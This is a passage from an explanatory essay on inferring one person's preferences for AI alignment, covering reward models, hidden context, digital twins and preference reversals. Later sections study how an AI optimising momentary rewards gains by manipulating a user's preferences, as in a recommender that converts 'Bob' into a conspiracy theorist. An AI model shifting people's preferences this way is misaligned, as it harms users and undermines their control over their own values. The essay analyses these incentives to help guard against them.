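Kaj Sotala's 2016 account instead draws on reinforcement learning, in which an agent can learn a *value function* that estimates how much reward a situation will eventually lead to. Sotala proposed that human values are mental representations that carry such estimates as feelings, and that these feelings vary with context. The thought of an empty evening may attract Ana when she is exhausted and depress her when she is lonely.

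Armstrong's basic unit is a comparison between two imagined situations, whereas Sotala starts with single concepts that each carry an emotional charge and derives comparisons from the charges. Sotala's account more easily explains how values change, since the brain keeps learning what leads to reward, and it easily accommodates someone who wants an apple today and an orange tomorrow. However, a craving has an emotional charge too. If Ana wants a cigarette and wishes she didn't, Armstrong can treat the wish as a meta-preference that reduces the weight of the craving. On Sotala's account, the wish would presumably be one more charged representation, and something else would have to decide between the wish and the craving.

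### What neuroscientists can identify

Neuroscientists have found brain signals that seem to track how strongly a preference is held. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported that when monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices, some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, fired according to how much the monkey valued a juice. Their firing didn't depend on where the juice appeared on the screen or which way the monkey had to move its eyes. In people, brain scans show that activity in the nearby ventromedial prefrontal cortex and in the ventral striatum tends to rise with how much they value something, whether food or money.

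This is encouraging for anyone who needs weights, but such a signal shows how much a person values something without showing what she values about it. If Ana's brain responds strongly to job B, we can't tell from the scan whether she is thinking of the free afternoons or of annoying her father. Researchers also identify these signals largely by comparing them with choices or stated prices. They assume that the monkey wants the juice it picks, so their measurements aren't independent evidence against the perverse reading that it wants the other one.

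In separate work on the content of thoughts, Jerry Tang and colleagues used brain scans in 2023 to reconstruct the gist of stories that people heard or silently imagined. The decoder needed about 16 hours of recordings from each person, worked poorly on anyone else, and failed when people deliberately thought of something different. Recovering the gist of a story is still far from identifying the two situations a person is comparing and the variables she is holding constant. Armstrong's agenda also requires judgements that she would make but hasn't made, which no scan can record.

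Armstrong described the use of neuroscience as mostly "science fiction superpowers" for the moment, though he hoped it could confirm, for example, that people are sincere when they call some effect on their judgement a bias. The commenter predicted that most neuroscientists would say the agenda's inferences are out of reach for at least ten years. In the meantime, Armstrong proposed to use ordinary evidence, along with a theory that explains where that evidence fails. What Ana says is good evidence when she is likely to be honest about her inner model. If she praises job A because her father is listening, her words don't match that model, and a machine can use the reason for the mismatch to detect other situations of the same kind.

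### What became of the agenda

By November 2019, Armstrong had condensed the agenda into *Ultra-simplified research agenda*, which gives more prominence to *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others believe and want. To infer what a person wants from what she does, an AI needs a human theory of mind. People use theirs without effort but can't easily explain it, and abilities of that kind are often the hardest to program, so Armstrong thought designers would have to build it in deliberately. He suggested that one way to define it is to look at how people internally model the value of hypothetical actions and events, which leads back to partial preferences.

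He later concentrated on the problem of the purple cubes. He called it *concept extrapolation*, which means extending a concept learned in one setting to a wider one without losing what people meant by it. He worked on it at Aligned AI, a company he founded with Rebecca Gorman. In one of its test problems, every smiling face in the labelled pictures has the word "HAPPY" written on it, and every sad face has the word "SAD". A program that learns to separate them may have learned to recognise either the faces or the words. It also gets unlabelled pictures in which the face and the word don't match, and its task is to discover that the labels fit two different concepts.

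This is a much smaller task than the 2019 agenda, because the designers know in advance that there are two features and anyone can say which was meant. If a machine discovered that Ana's idea of free time could either include or exclude evenings on call, it could ask her which she meant, but she might never have decided.

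## How well do present methods recover one person's preferences?

Armstrong's agenda depends on judgements that scanners can't record and interviewers don't have time to ask for. Developers now use a much simpler method to learn people's preferences. They show people two answers from a language model, record which one each person prefers, and fit a *reward model*, a program that gives every possible answer a score. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

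### Fitting scores to choices

The standard way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers, it sets the probability that a person picks a at

P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))).

This is the Boltzmann formula again, applied to two options with β equal to 1. The probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the scores. The developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

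Suppose a program offers Ana jobs A and B in 100 separate sessions, and she picks A in 60 of them. If p is the model's probability that she picks A, the fit maximises 60 ln p + 40 ln(1 − p), which gives p = 0.6. A's score is therefore higher than B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In practice, a neural network computes the scores from the text of the question and the answer, so it can also score answers that nobody has compared.

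This method assumes a solution to most of the structure problem. Since every answer gets one number, the ranking must be complete and transitive. If Ana always preferred flat Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z, the best fit would give all three flats the same score, as if she had chosen between them at random. The method also assumes that everyone who supplied the data shares one scale, which stays the same from day to day, so it must treat any conflict between recorded choices as noise.

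### When the conflict isn't noise

Suppose Ana has a reason for choosing differently in different sessions. In 60% of them she is thinking about the rent, and A is worth 1 to her and B 0. In the other 40% she is exhausted, and A is worth 0 and B 10. She always chooses the option worth more to her at the time. On average, A is worth 0.6 to her and B 4. But the program receives the same 60 choices of A and 40 of B as before, so the fitted model still gives A a value 0.41 higher than B's.

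A designer who accepts the average as the standard and has a common scale for her two moods will still get the wrong job for her by this method. One can reasonably object that the average may not be the right standard, or that nobody could construct such a scale.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects a person's choices but isn't an input to the reward model *hidden context*. This can be who is choosing, but also the day of the week, the standard she was applying or a lapse of attention. They proved that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, the fitted scores rank options by their average chance of beating another option. This is the voting method known as Borda's rule, and in Ana's case her sessions take the place of voters.

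The other offers on the list can therefore affect the result, as in the earlier example of Borda's rule. When job C is added, Ana ranks A above B above C if she is thinking about the rent, and B above C above A if she is exhausted. A wins 60% of its comparisons against each of the others. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. The fitted model now puts B above A by about 0.3, although Ana's choices between A and B haven't changed and she would never choose C from the three. If the extra offer had been a slightly worse version of A, it would have raised A's score relative to B's instead.

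No way of processing the comparisons can solve this in general. Suppose B were worth 1 to Ana when she is exhausted, not 10. Its average value would be 0.4, less than A's 0.6, but she would make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited comparisons, no fixed procedure can always recover the ranking by average utility.

They also found that the usual method works when hidden context shifts each option's value independently and with the same distribution. The fitted ranking then matches the ranking by average utility, except for some unusual distributions. That condition is plausible for small lapses of attention. It fails for Ana because B's value varies far more than A's and rises when A's falls.

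Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest detecting the problem with reward models that output a distribution of scores for each answer, which should be wide where hidden context matters. They tested this on Anthropic data in which some raters had been instructed to pick the more helpful of two answers and others the more harmless one. The models' input didn't include which instruction a rater had followed. The visible text could explain 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined.

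Training on the combined data also made an ordinary reward model worse at rejecting harmful answers. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving one, it scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time, compared with 3.7% for a model trained on harmlessness data alone. When the researchers judged each answer by the low end of its score distribution, one version of their method lowered this to 13.4% but was slightly less accurate about helpfulness.

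This would not be enough for Ana's two jobs, because a 60% chance of choosing A could come from a small gap between the averages with little variation, or from a large gap with a lot of variation. If the distributions are bell-shaped, as in one version of the method, A's average must be higher than B's either way.

### From groups to one person

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much a method can lose when it learns from people who want different things. An ordinary reward model trained on these people's combined choices represents a "mythical user", in the paper's term, whose tastes may match nobody's. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility for the users to the average utility the method achieves. A perfect method has a distortion of 1. In the example of Ana's two moods, the ratio is 4 to 0.6, or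 about 6.7.

The model assumes that every user has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula with the same β. When each user makes only one comparison and β is large, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2, and reinforcement learning from human feedback has a distortion of at least about β. Developers usually also require the trained model to stay close to the original one, and the distortion of reinforcement learning from human feedback can then grow exponentially with β. If the two answers in each comparison are drawn in a correlated way, it may have no upper bound in terms of β. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a model that no permitted rival would beat in head-to-head comparisons, keeps the distortion at about β/2 in all these cases.

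These results are about groups and don't automatically apply to one person. Gölz and colleagues point out that if someone with fixed utilities repeated each comparison many times, the answers would reveal those utilities, apart from an added constant, and the distortion would be 1. So if Ana's tastes are stable and her mistakes follow the formula, repeating the comparisons enough times will recover what she wants.

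But the same mathematics applies to Ana alone if her moods change and nobody records them, because each session can count as a new user. Her mistakes then help show how strong her preferences are. Suppose she follows the Boltzmann formula within each session, with β equal to 1 on the original scale of 0 to 10. When she is thinking about the rent, she picks A only 73% of the time, because it is worth 1 more than B. When she is exhausted, she almost always picks B. Overall she picks A 44% of the time, and the fitted model correctly favours B. Once β is above about 1.6, the model wrongly favours A, because she chooses so reliably that a slight preference looks much like a strong one.

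### How much, as well as which

Strength of preference also matters when one person has to choose between whole models. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) assumes that a model has to satisfy only its developer's preferences. It proves that no method that uses only comparisons of answers, even error-free ones, can always find the best available model. Since the proof doesn't combine different people's preferences, the result applies directly to Ana.

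Suppose Ana can have one of two assistants. The first writes better thank-you notes, and the second is better at spotting unfair clauses in contracts. If she compares their answers on one task of each kind, she will prefer each assistant once. Ana cares more about contracts, so the second assistant is better for her. Someone who cared mainly about thank-you notes would be better off with the first, but would make the same two choices. A method that uses only these choices must therefore give both people the same assistant.

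This is consistent with what Gölz and colleagues say about repeated comparisons, because they rely on errors of a known form to reveal how strong a preference is. Whitfill and Slocum doubt that real errors are so informative. People will nearly always prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and sound medical advice to dangerous advice. The formula would treat these two improvements as equally important. Most datasets also contain only one judgement of each pair, so they don't show how often a person would choose each answer.

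They propose asking how much money a person would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. This would work for Ana's two moods. She would name 1 euro for A over B in 60% of sessions and 10 euros for B over A in the rest. The fit that minimises squared error puts B ahead by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 euros, which is the difference between her average values.

Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 such judgements from five people, who reported that naming a sum took roughly 6% to 10% longer than only choosing the better answer. In one experiment, people judged answers to three prompts and then said which of two models they preferred, where the models differed only on those prompts. Training on the sums of money picked a model that the person liked at least as well as the alternative in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on ordinary choices. The two methods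 disagreed in only 48 cases, where the figures were 91.7% for sums of money and 33.3% for choices.

With full-scale training, the gain was smaller. The model trained on sums of money chose the preferred answer about as often as the other model, 51.6% against 51.1%. It did better when each choice was weighted by its price, 56.7% against 52.8%.

Nobody in these experiments paid, and people may name sums they would never hand over. Whitfill and Slocum also assume that an extra euro is always worth the same to a person, but a euro may well mean more to Ana on days when she is worrying about the rent. To compare people, they divide each person's figures by the standard deviation of those figures, which raises the problems of normalisation discussed earlier, though this step is unnecessary when we study only Ana.

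### Simulated copies of real people

Another approach is to ask a person many questions once, then have a language model answer new questions as she would. Researchers call the result a *digital twin* and can test it by comparing its answers with hers. She won't give exactly the same answers if they ask again two weeks later, so her own consistency is a natural benchmark.

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI system interview 1,052 American adults by voice for about two hours each. The participants also took a large social survey and a personality test, and played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. They repeated the survey, test and games two weeks later. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 plays each participant, with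 that person's interview and survey answers in its prompt. The researchers removed the answers to the questions they were testing and to questions that overlapped substantially with them.

| Measure | Simulation from demographics | Simulation from interview and survey | Participants two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers matched | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Personality traits, correlation | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
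| Economic games, average error on a scale of 0 to 1 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

In the survey, the simulation matches people's answers 92% as often as people repeat their own, but much of that accuracy requires no knowledge of the individual. Always guessing the most common answer would be right 59.3% of the time. The simulation uses information about the person to gain 13.5 points, about two thirds of the 20.2 points between that guess and the participants' own consistency. The simulation based on interviews alone scored 69.4% with the full transcript, and still scored 67.1% with a random 80% of the interview removed.

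Of these measures, the games come closest to measuring preferences in the sense used here, because people had to choose between outcomes and accept the result. The interviews and surveys didn't help predict these choices. Guessing the average choice gave an error of 0.28, about the same as the simulations did. Park and colleagues attribute this to *hyper-rationality*, since the simulated people chose closer to what would earn the most money than real people do. They suggest that an interview may show what someone says she values without showing how she acts on it when money or reputation is at stake.

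Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, published a similar dataset that other researchers can use. They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions over three rounds, then repeated 88 of the questions in a fourth. These 88 covered experiments on judgement and choice, and whether participants would buy each of 40 products at a given price. On a measure that gives partial credit for near misses, the digital twins scored 71.7% and the participants' own repeated answers scored 81.7%. Toubia and colleagues report this as 88% of the human benchmark. Random guessing scores 59.2%, which is 72% of the same benchmark.

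The twins' choices were also too orderly. One experiment tested the independence axiom with a well-known pair of gambles, the Allais problem. Participants were divided between the options and violated the axiom as a group, while every twin chose the safer gamble. In another experiment, about 45% of participants but only 4% of the twins refused a vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death and prevented a 10% risk. A twin that silently replaces Ana's choices with ones a designer might think wiser is no use for finding out what she prefers.

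Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) reported less favourable results from a larger test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same participants to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods.

| What the language model knew | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
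| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no language model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here again gives partial credit for near misses, while the correlation measures how well the twins reproduce differences between people. One can improve without the other. If one person rates her feeling of losing control at 2 out of 7 and another rates hers at 4, a model that answers 3 for both is off by one point each time. A model that answers 3 and 5 is also off by one point each time, but it correctly gives the second person the higher rating. The 500 answers improved the correlation but barely changed accuracy. On average, the twins' answers were closer to those of the model given no information about the person than to the person's own.

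These results partly reflect the models of the time. Peng and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1, and several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall. Park and colleagues repeated one of their tests with the newer Claude model and the richer interviews, and got the opposite result. On the survey, the simulation agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64%. But Park and colleagues asked about opinions that often resemble what people had talked about for two hours, whereas Peng and colleagues deliberately used new material.

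*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, September 2026) suggests that better models haven't removed the difficulty. Wang and colleagues rebuilt 12 behavioural studies with Toubia and colleagues' data and added a study of political attitudes, where knowing a person's party ought to help. The twins could reproduce average effects but gave little information about which individuals differed from the average. Wang and colleagues illustrate how both can be true: shuffling the simulated answers at random among the participants would leave the averages unchanged but remove any information about particular people.

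So a twin built from a long interview with Ana would probably predict her opinions on familiar subjects fairly well, and her choice between A and B much less reliably. Even a perfect twin would show only what she would do. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that someone would still have to decide which of those actions were mistakes.

### Reward models for one user

A developer can also fit a reward model to one user's choices, or let a shared model take her history into account. In *PRISM-X* (2026), for example, the language model receives each user's request along with a short list of numbers learned from her own ratings. The paper compares this with training on everyone's ratings together, and draws on 68,371 ratings from 8,011 conversations.

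Most users leave too little data to recover their preferences. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes a benchmark built partly from a public collection of 33,000 conversations with 13,383 users. The researchers kept only users with at least five comparisons, requests that could plausibly call for a personal answer, and pairs of answers on which automatic judges disagreed. This left 131 users, about 1%.

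Models do moderately well on such benchmarks. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best general-purpose model, Gemini 3 Flash, scores below 76% accuracy in every subject area, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger models aren't consistently better. An oracle gets nearly everything right on this benchmark, so inconsistent labels can't explain much of the shortfall.

Real people's choices are less consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. Ten people are very few, but the result suggests that a reward model with 76% accuracy might match a person's choices more often than she would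 repeat them.

This can happen because a person's own consistency isn't necessarily an upper limit on a model's accuracy. Suppose, ignoring ties, that Ana favours one answer in every pair and picks it 80% of the time. When she sees a pair again, she repeats her earlier choice with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A model that knew which answer she favoured would match her choices 80% of the time. Now suppose she has a firm preference in about 36% of the pairs and picks at random in the rest. She again repeats herself 68% of the time, since 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68, but no model can do better than 68%, and in most pairs she has no preference to recover.

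The retest figure alone can't distinguish these cases, and a third session wouldn't help. Ana would make the same choice all three times in 52% of pairs whether she picks her favourite 80% of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³) or has firm preferences about only 36% of the pairs and chooses at random on the rest (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.25). A researcher would have to repeat each pair many times to see whether she picks the same option about 80% of the time in every pair, or 100% of the time in some and 50% in others, and she would have to forget her earlier answers each time.

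*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dealt with the inconsistency by testing its models only on pairs where people had called one answer much better. This makes the test cleaner, but it leaves out the close decisions, where someone like Ana is most likely to want help.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) goes further and rejects the assumption that inconsistency is only noise. Some recorded answers may reflect no attitude, and others an attitude that the question produced. The paper proposes scoring each person's reliability by whether her answers stay the same after a delay, a change of wording, a change in the order of the options and other such checks, and giving unreliable answers less weight in training. This would sensibly discount someone who clicks at random, but it would also discount Ana with her two moods. She would repeat an earlier choice only 52% of the time (0.6² +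 0.4²), hardly more than someone tossing a coin, although she has a definite preference in every session and sometimes a very strong one.

### Language models as the agents studied

Researchers have applied the same methods to language models. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of described outcomes, and found that a single utility function fitted the choices better as models became more capable. They also tested whether models valued a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' values, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires. They concluded that these models are developing value systems that nobody deliberately gave them, and proposed ways to measure and change these value systems.

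In one respect, a language model is a much easier subject than Ana. Researchers can ask it the same question thousands of times from the same starting point, and it won't remember its earlier answers or get tired. Gölz and colleagues need such repeated comparisons to recover a fixed utility function.

The condition that the utilities stay fixed is harder to meet. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reported in 2025 that models' answers to questions about values can shift considerably when the questions are presented slightly differently. If so, the wording is hidden context, like Ana's moods. One can average over many wordings, but by Siththaranjan and colleagues' theorem, the fitted scores will then rank outcomes by how often they win comparisons across those wordings. That ranking may be coherent even if no single wording produces it.

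Forcing a model to choose between two outcomes also hides any gaps in its ranking, as it did in Ana's. Researchers can reveal these gaps by repeating the question with one outcome slightly improved, as with A and A+.

The coherence that Mazeika and colleagues found is therefore evidence about how the models choose when asked in a particular way. It is better evidence of a preference where the ranking stays the same when the questions are reworded, and also predicts what the model does while carrying out a task, when nobody is asking about its values.

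## Which answer counts when questions, time and reflection change it?

Averaging over Ana's moods, or over many wordings of the same question, makes sense if every answer is an imperfect reading of one fixed preference. There is good evidence that people often don't have a fixed preference. Their ranking of two options can depend on how somebody asks, and it can change over time, sometimes because of the machine used to learn it.

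### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, the psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) paired bets with about the same average payoff. In each pair, the P bet offered a high probability of a modest win, and the $ bet offered a lower probability of a large win.

| Bet | Win | Lose | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
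| P | $4 with probability 0.99 | $1 with probability 0.01 | $3.95 |
| $ | $16 with probability 0.33 | $2 with probability 0.67 | $3.94 |

A utility function gives each bet one number, so the bet a person would choose should also be the one she would charge more for. In the first experiment, 173 male students chose one bet from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. In the six pairs that Lichtenstein and Slovic report, 127 students (73%) priced the $ bet higher every time they had chosen the P bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 144 students never made it.

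The students had marked how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, on a scale from 1 to 4. When they chose the P bet, their average rating was 3.10 if they later reversed themselves and 3.06 if they didn't, so those who reversed weren't simply indifferent.

Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested whether careless mistakes could explain the reversals. Suppose a student truly prefers the P bet with probability p, and reports the opposite of his true ranking at one fixed rate when choosing and another when pricing. The observed frequencies then give p(1 − p) = 0.295, which is impossible because p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.25. The closest possible value, p = 0.5, would make the two kinds of reversal equally common. But students chose the P bet and priced the $ bet higher in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in 3.1%.

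The effect was smaller, but still clear, when students named the most they would pay for a bet instead of the least they would accept. It also appeared in a third experiment, in which 14 students played for real money and answered each question three times, with reminders of their earlier answers. The experimenters then tried to talk 11 of them out of their reversals. Six gave in after a little persuasion. Three changed an answer only when the experimenters described a money pump, in which they would sell the student the $ bet at his own price, swap it for the P bet he preferred, buy that back at his lower price, and start again. The other two refused to change either answer and insisted that both showed how they really felt.

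In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972; journal version 1973), Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. The players used their own money, and seven of the 44 who finished a game worked as dealers. After a player named a selling price for a bet, a spin of the roulette wheel determined the dealer's offer. If the offer was at least as high as her price, she sold the bet for that offer. Otherwise, she played it. Her price affected whether she sold but not the amount offered, so she had no reason to name a false one. Players chose the P bet 229 times and priced the $ bet higher in 185 of those cases (81%). When they chose the $ bet, they priced the P bet higher 10% of the time.

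The casino game also included bets that lose money on average, where the $ bet carries a small chance of a large loss. Players who chose the $ bet later gave it a worse price than the other bet 76% of the time. This counts against the idea that people ask high prices because they enjoy gambling and want to keep their bets, since that would have raised the price of the $ bet here too. The result is a little less secure than the one for winning bets because Lichtenstein and Slovic had to leave out 182 of 530 pairs, mostly because a player had put a positive price on one bet and a negative price on the other.

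They explain the reversals by how people price bets. To price an attractive bet, people start with the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the odds, but not far enough. They have no such starting point when choosing between two bets. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding as it applied to economics, but reported in 1979 that it persisted under their own controls. *Attentional Shifts and Preference Reversals*, an eye-tracking study, adds direct evidence that attention contributes to the reversals.

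Language models show the pattern too. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* describes 25,920 calls to four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The models chose between bets in some sessions and priced them in others. They frequently chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, and their choices and prices often disagreed even at the highest reasoning settings.

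### Is there a preference underneath?

Suppose Ana chooses job B when she sees both offers side by side, but would want more money to give up A than to give up B, because a question about money makes her think about pay. A program with both answers must decide which to act on.

On one view, people *construct* their preferences when somebody asks, out of whatever the question brings to mind, so neither of Ana's answers reports a preference she already had. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence for this from several fields. More people favour a medical treatment when a doctor describes its results as survival rates than as equivalent death rates. After making a choice, people tend to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, and this happens most often when their original preference was weak or uncertain, as Ana's was between A and B.

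Others reply that something stable lies beneath the changing answers. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) found that people ranked gambles differently when they rated them than when they priced them. Under certain conditions, however, the same two scales explained both sets of answers. One scale measured how likely a win felt (s), and the other measured how good it would be (u). Ratings fitted the sum of the two and prices fitted their product. For example, suppose a safe bet has s = 0.9 and u = 0.2, and a risky bet has s = 0.4 and u = 0.6. The safe bet would be rated higher, because its sum is 1.1 against 1.0, but the risky bet would be priced higher, because its product is 0.24 against 0.18.

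The scales may be stable, but someone must still decide whether to add or multiply them to rank the bets. Expected utility theory multiplies, which favours the ranking implied by the prices, whereas Lichtenstein and Slovic thought people mostly went wrong when pricing. The two rules agree whenever one option is better on both scales. So Ana would probably put B above C however she was asked, since B pays more and leaves her the same free time. A cautious designer could keep only the comparisons that stay the same under every reasonable way of asking. The resulting preference would be incomplete, and would probably leave A and B unranked.

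In a forum exchange about such inconsistencies, a critic of Nesov described human preferences as a graph with loops and missing arrows, and doubted that there was one right way to repair it. Nesov replied that the correct answer to a question differs from the answer a person gives. He said that if he realises he has made an error, he doesn't want anybody to treat it as correct by definition. The critic objected that this still requires some way to tell correct answers from errors, and asked whether Nesov also believed in an ideal market price that real trading distorts.

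The students in the third experiment provide some evidence for both of them. Most came to treat one of their answers as a mistake, as Nesov would expect, although the experimenters' pressure may have created the new answer rather than uncovered an old one. The two who held out understood the charge of inconsistency and rejected it.

### When the machine changes the person

Even if Ana gave the same answer to every form of the question today, she might give a different one in ten years. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process to cover this. The model adds a *cognitive state*, θ, to the world state, s. The cognitive state includes everything about a person that affects her evaluations, such as her beliefs and emotions, and each θ has its own reward function R_θ. When the machine takes action a,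 the world and the person move together to a new pair (s′, θ′) with probability T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a). The machine's actions can therefore change the person's preferences as well as the world.

If some policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have, the machine can follow it. Otherwise, Carroll and colleagues call the situation *normatively ambiguous*. In their main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and showing him one has a reward of −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one he sees after that has a reward of 100. The original Bob wants the machine never to show him any, even if he later changes his mind, while the converted Bob wants it to always show him more.

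They compare eight objectives that a designer could give the machine.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | At each moment, the person as she is then | Rewards turning her into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end, for the whole history | Ignores every earlier self, so manipulation pays even sooner |
| Initial reward | The person at the start, for the whole history | Can lock her into her first preferences, or make her later self miserable |
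| Natural shifts | The person as she would have become without the machine | Can't aim for better preferences than those, and can still encourage influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | As in real-time reward, but the machine must leave the course of her preferences unchanged | Often permits little more than doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Limits what the machine can do, and some influence pays off at once |
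| Privileged reward | One reward function that the designer selects as correct | Someone has to select it, and pursuing it can still change her |
| ParetoUD | Every reward function she could come to have | Often permits only doing nothing |

Recommender systems that learn from clicks resemble the first of these objectives, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. With Bob, the machine loses 100 on its first step and gains 100 on every later one, so conversion produces a net gain if the machine plans more than two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for simple cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the person's average reward can be higher after the change than without it, a machine that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

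Shortening the horizon doesn't reliably solve the problem. Clickbait gets a click today but loses the site its users' trust later, and only a system with a longer horizon counts that loss. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

A machine can have a reason to change Ana's preferences even if it only ever consults the ones she started with. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. A machine that serves this ambition will push him into a life of poetry, which he hates once he is living it. By his initial reward function, the machine should still keep encouraging him.

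ParetoUD, their own proposal, permits a policy only if every reward function the person could come to have ranks it at least as high as doing nothing. Among the permitted policies, it selects one that is Pareto optimal for those reward functions. This protects all her possible selves, but it also gives each a veto, including selves who would exist only if the assistant manipulated her. If an assistant could turn Ana into someone who despises leisure, that hypothetical Ana could block it from helping the real Ana find free time.

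Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same numbers in Bob's example can fit a different story, in which the influence seems welcome. For instance, a teacher might make a pupil sit through music he dislikes until he comes to love it. So the formal model alone isn't always enough to determine which objective is right. Better measurement wouldn't remove the difficulty, because they had already assumed that the machine knows all the reward functions and how they change. As with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, someone has to supply a normative assumption, in this case about which changes are legitimate.

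### Limiting influence instead of forbidding it

Kanwal and Tran think ParetoUD would recommend inaction in most real situations. They see influence as unavoidable and sometimes good, as in education, and want to regulate it. In their model, the machine tries to raise its estimate of a person's true well-being over a whole history, subject to five constraints:

- Inner coherence: the conflict between her momentary wants, goals, identity and values must stay below a set limit.
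- Reflective endorsement: looking back at the end, she must not be too dissatisfied with what happened.
- Bounded influence: her preferences must stay close to where they would have been under some baseline policy.
- Epistemic integrity: the machine must not make her factual beliefs less accurate, on average, where her preferences depend on them.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less certain the machine is about what she wants, the more it must keep her options open.

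Reflective endorsement consults the person at the end, so by itself it has the same weakness as the final-reward objective: a machine could satisfy it by making her easy to satisfy. The limit on influence has to prevent this. Kanwal and Tran measure influence at time t as

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]),

the distance between her average preference state under the machine's policy π and under the baseline π₀. They cap both Δ(t) at each moment and its sum over time. Because the formula compares averages, it can miss large effects. Suppose a machine tosses a coin and then pushes the weight Ana gives to pay either up by 0.3 or down by 0.3. Her average weight is the same as before, so this counts as no influence at all. And though Kanwal and Tran want the cap on Δ(t) to limit the speed of change, it limits only her distance from the baseline, so a sudden jump up to the cap is acceptable.

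These faults seem fixable, for example by comparing whole distributions instead of averages. Choosing a baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention for some purposes and a human tutor for education. They acknowledge that a baseline without intervention is unsuitable when a person's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. They treat the distances, limits and baseline as open questions that involve normative commitments.

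*Static vs Dynamic Alignment* argues that training is likely to produce static alignment, in which the machine's aims match what someone wanted at the time of training, but that dynamic alignment, in which they follow what she wants now, would be better. Dynamic alignment would avoid holding Ana to an old answer. But if the machine adds up her satisfaction over many moments and can influence what she wants, it has the same incentive as Bob's recommender.

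### Defining a preference by a process

Perhaps the answer that should count is one Ana hasn't given yet but would give after thinking it through. Nesov allowed for this in his 2010 reply to Dai, where he said that a process of discovery is enough to define a preference. The preference can then be defined before anyone knows what it is, just as "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π" has an exact meaning although nobody knows the digit. A machine with such a goal would have *logical uncertainty* about it, meaning it has the full definition but hasn't worked out everything that follows from it.

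Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed a goal of this kind in his 2004 essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He starts with a man who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this should give him box B. Yudkowsky extends the idea from one false belief to the other limits on people's judgement. The machine should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. He wanted it to act where these extrapolated wishes agree, and to be wary where it can't predict them, where they conflict, or where they are so far from people's present views that it would struggle to explain them. Carroll and colleagues class this as a privileged reward, chosen by the extrapolation process instead of directly by a designer.

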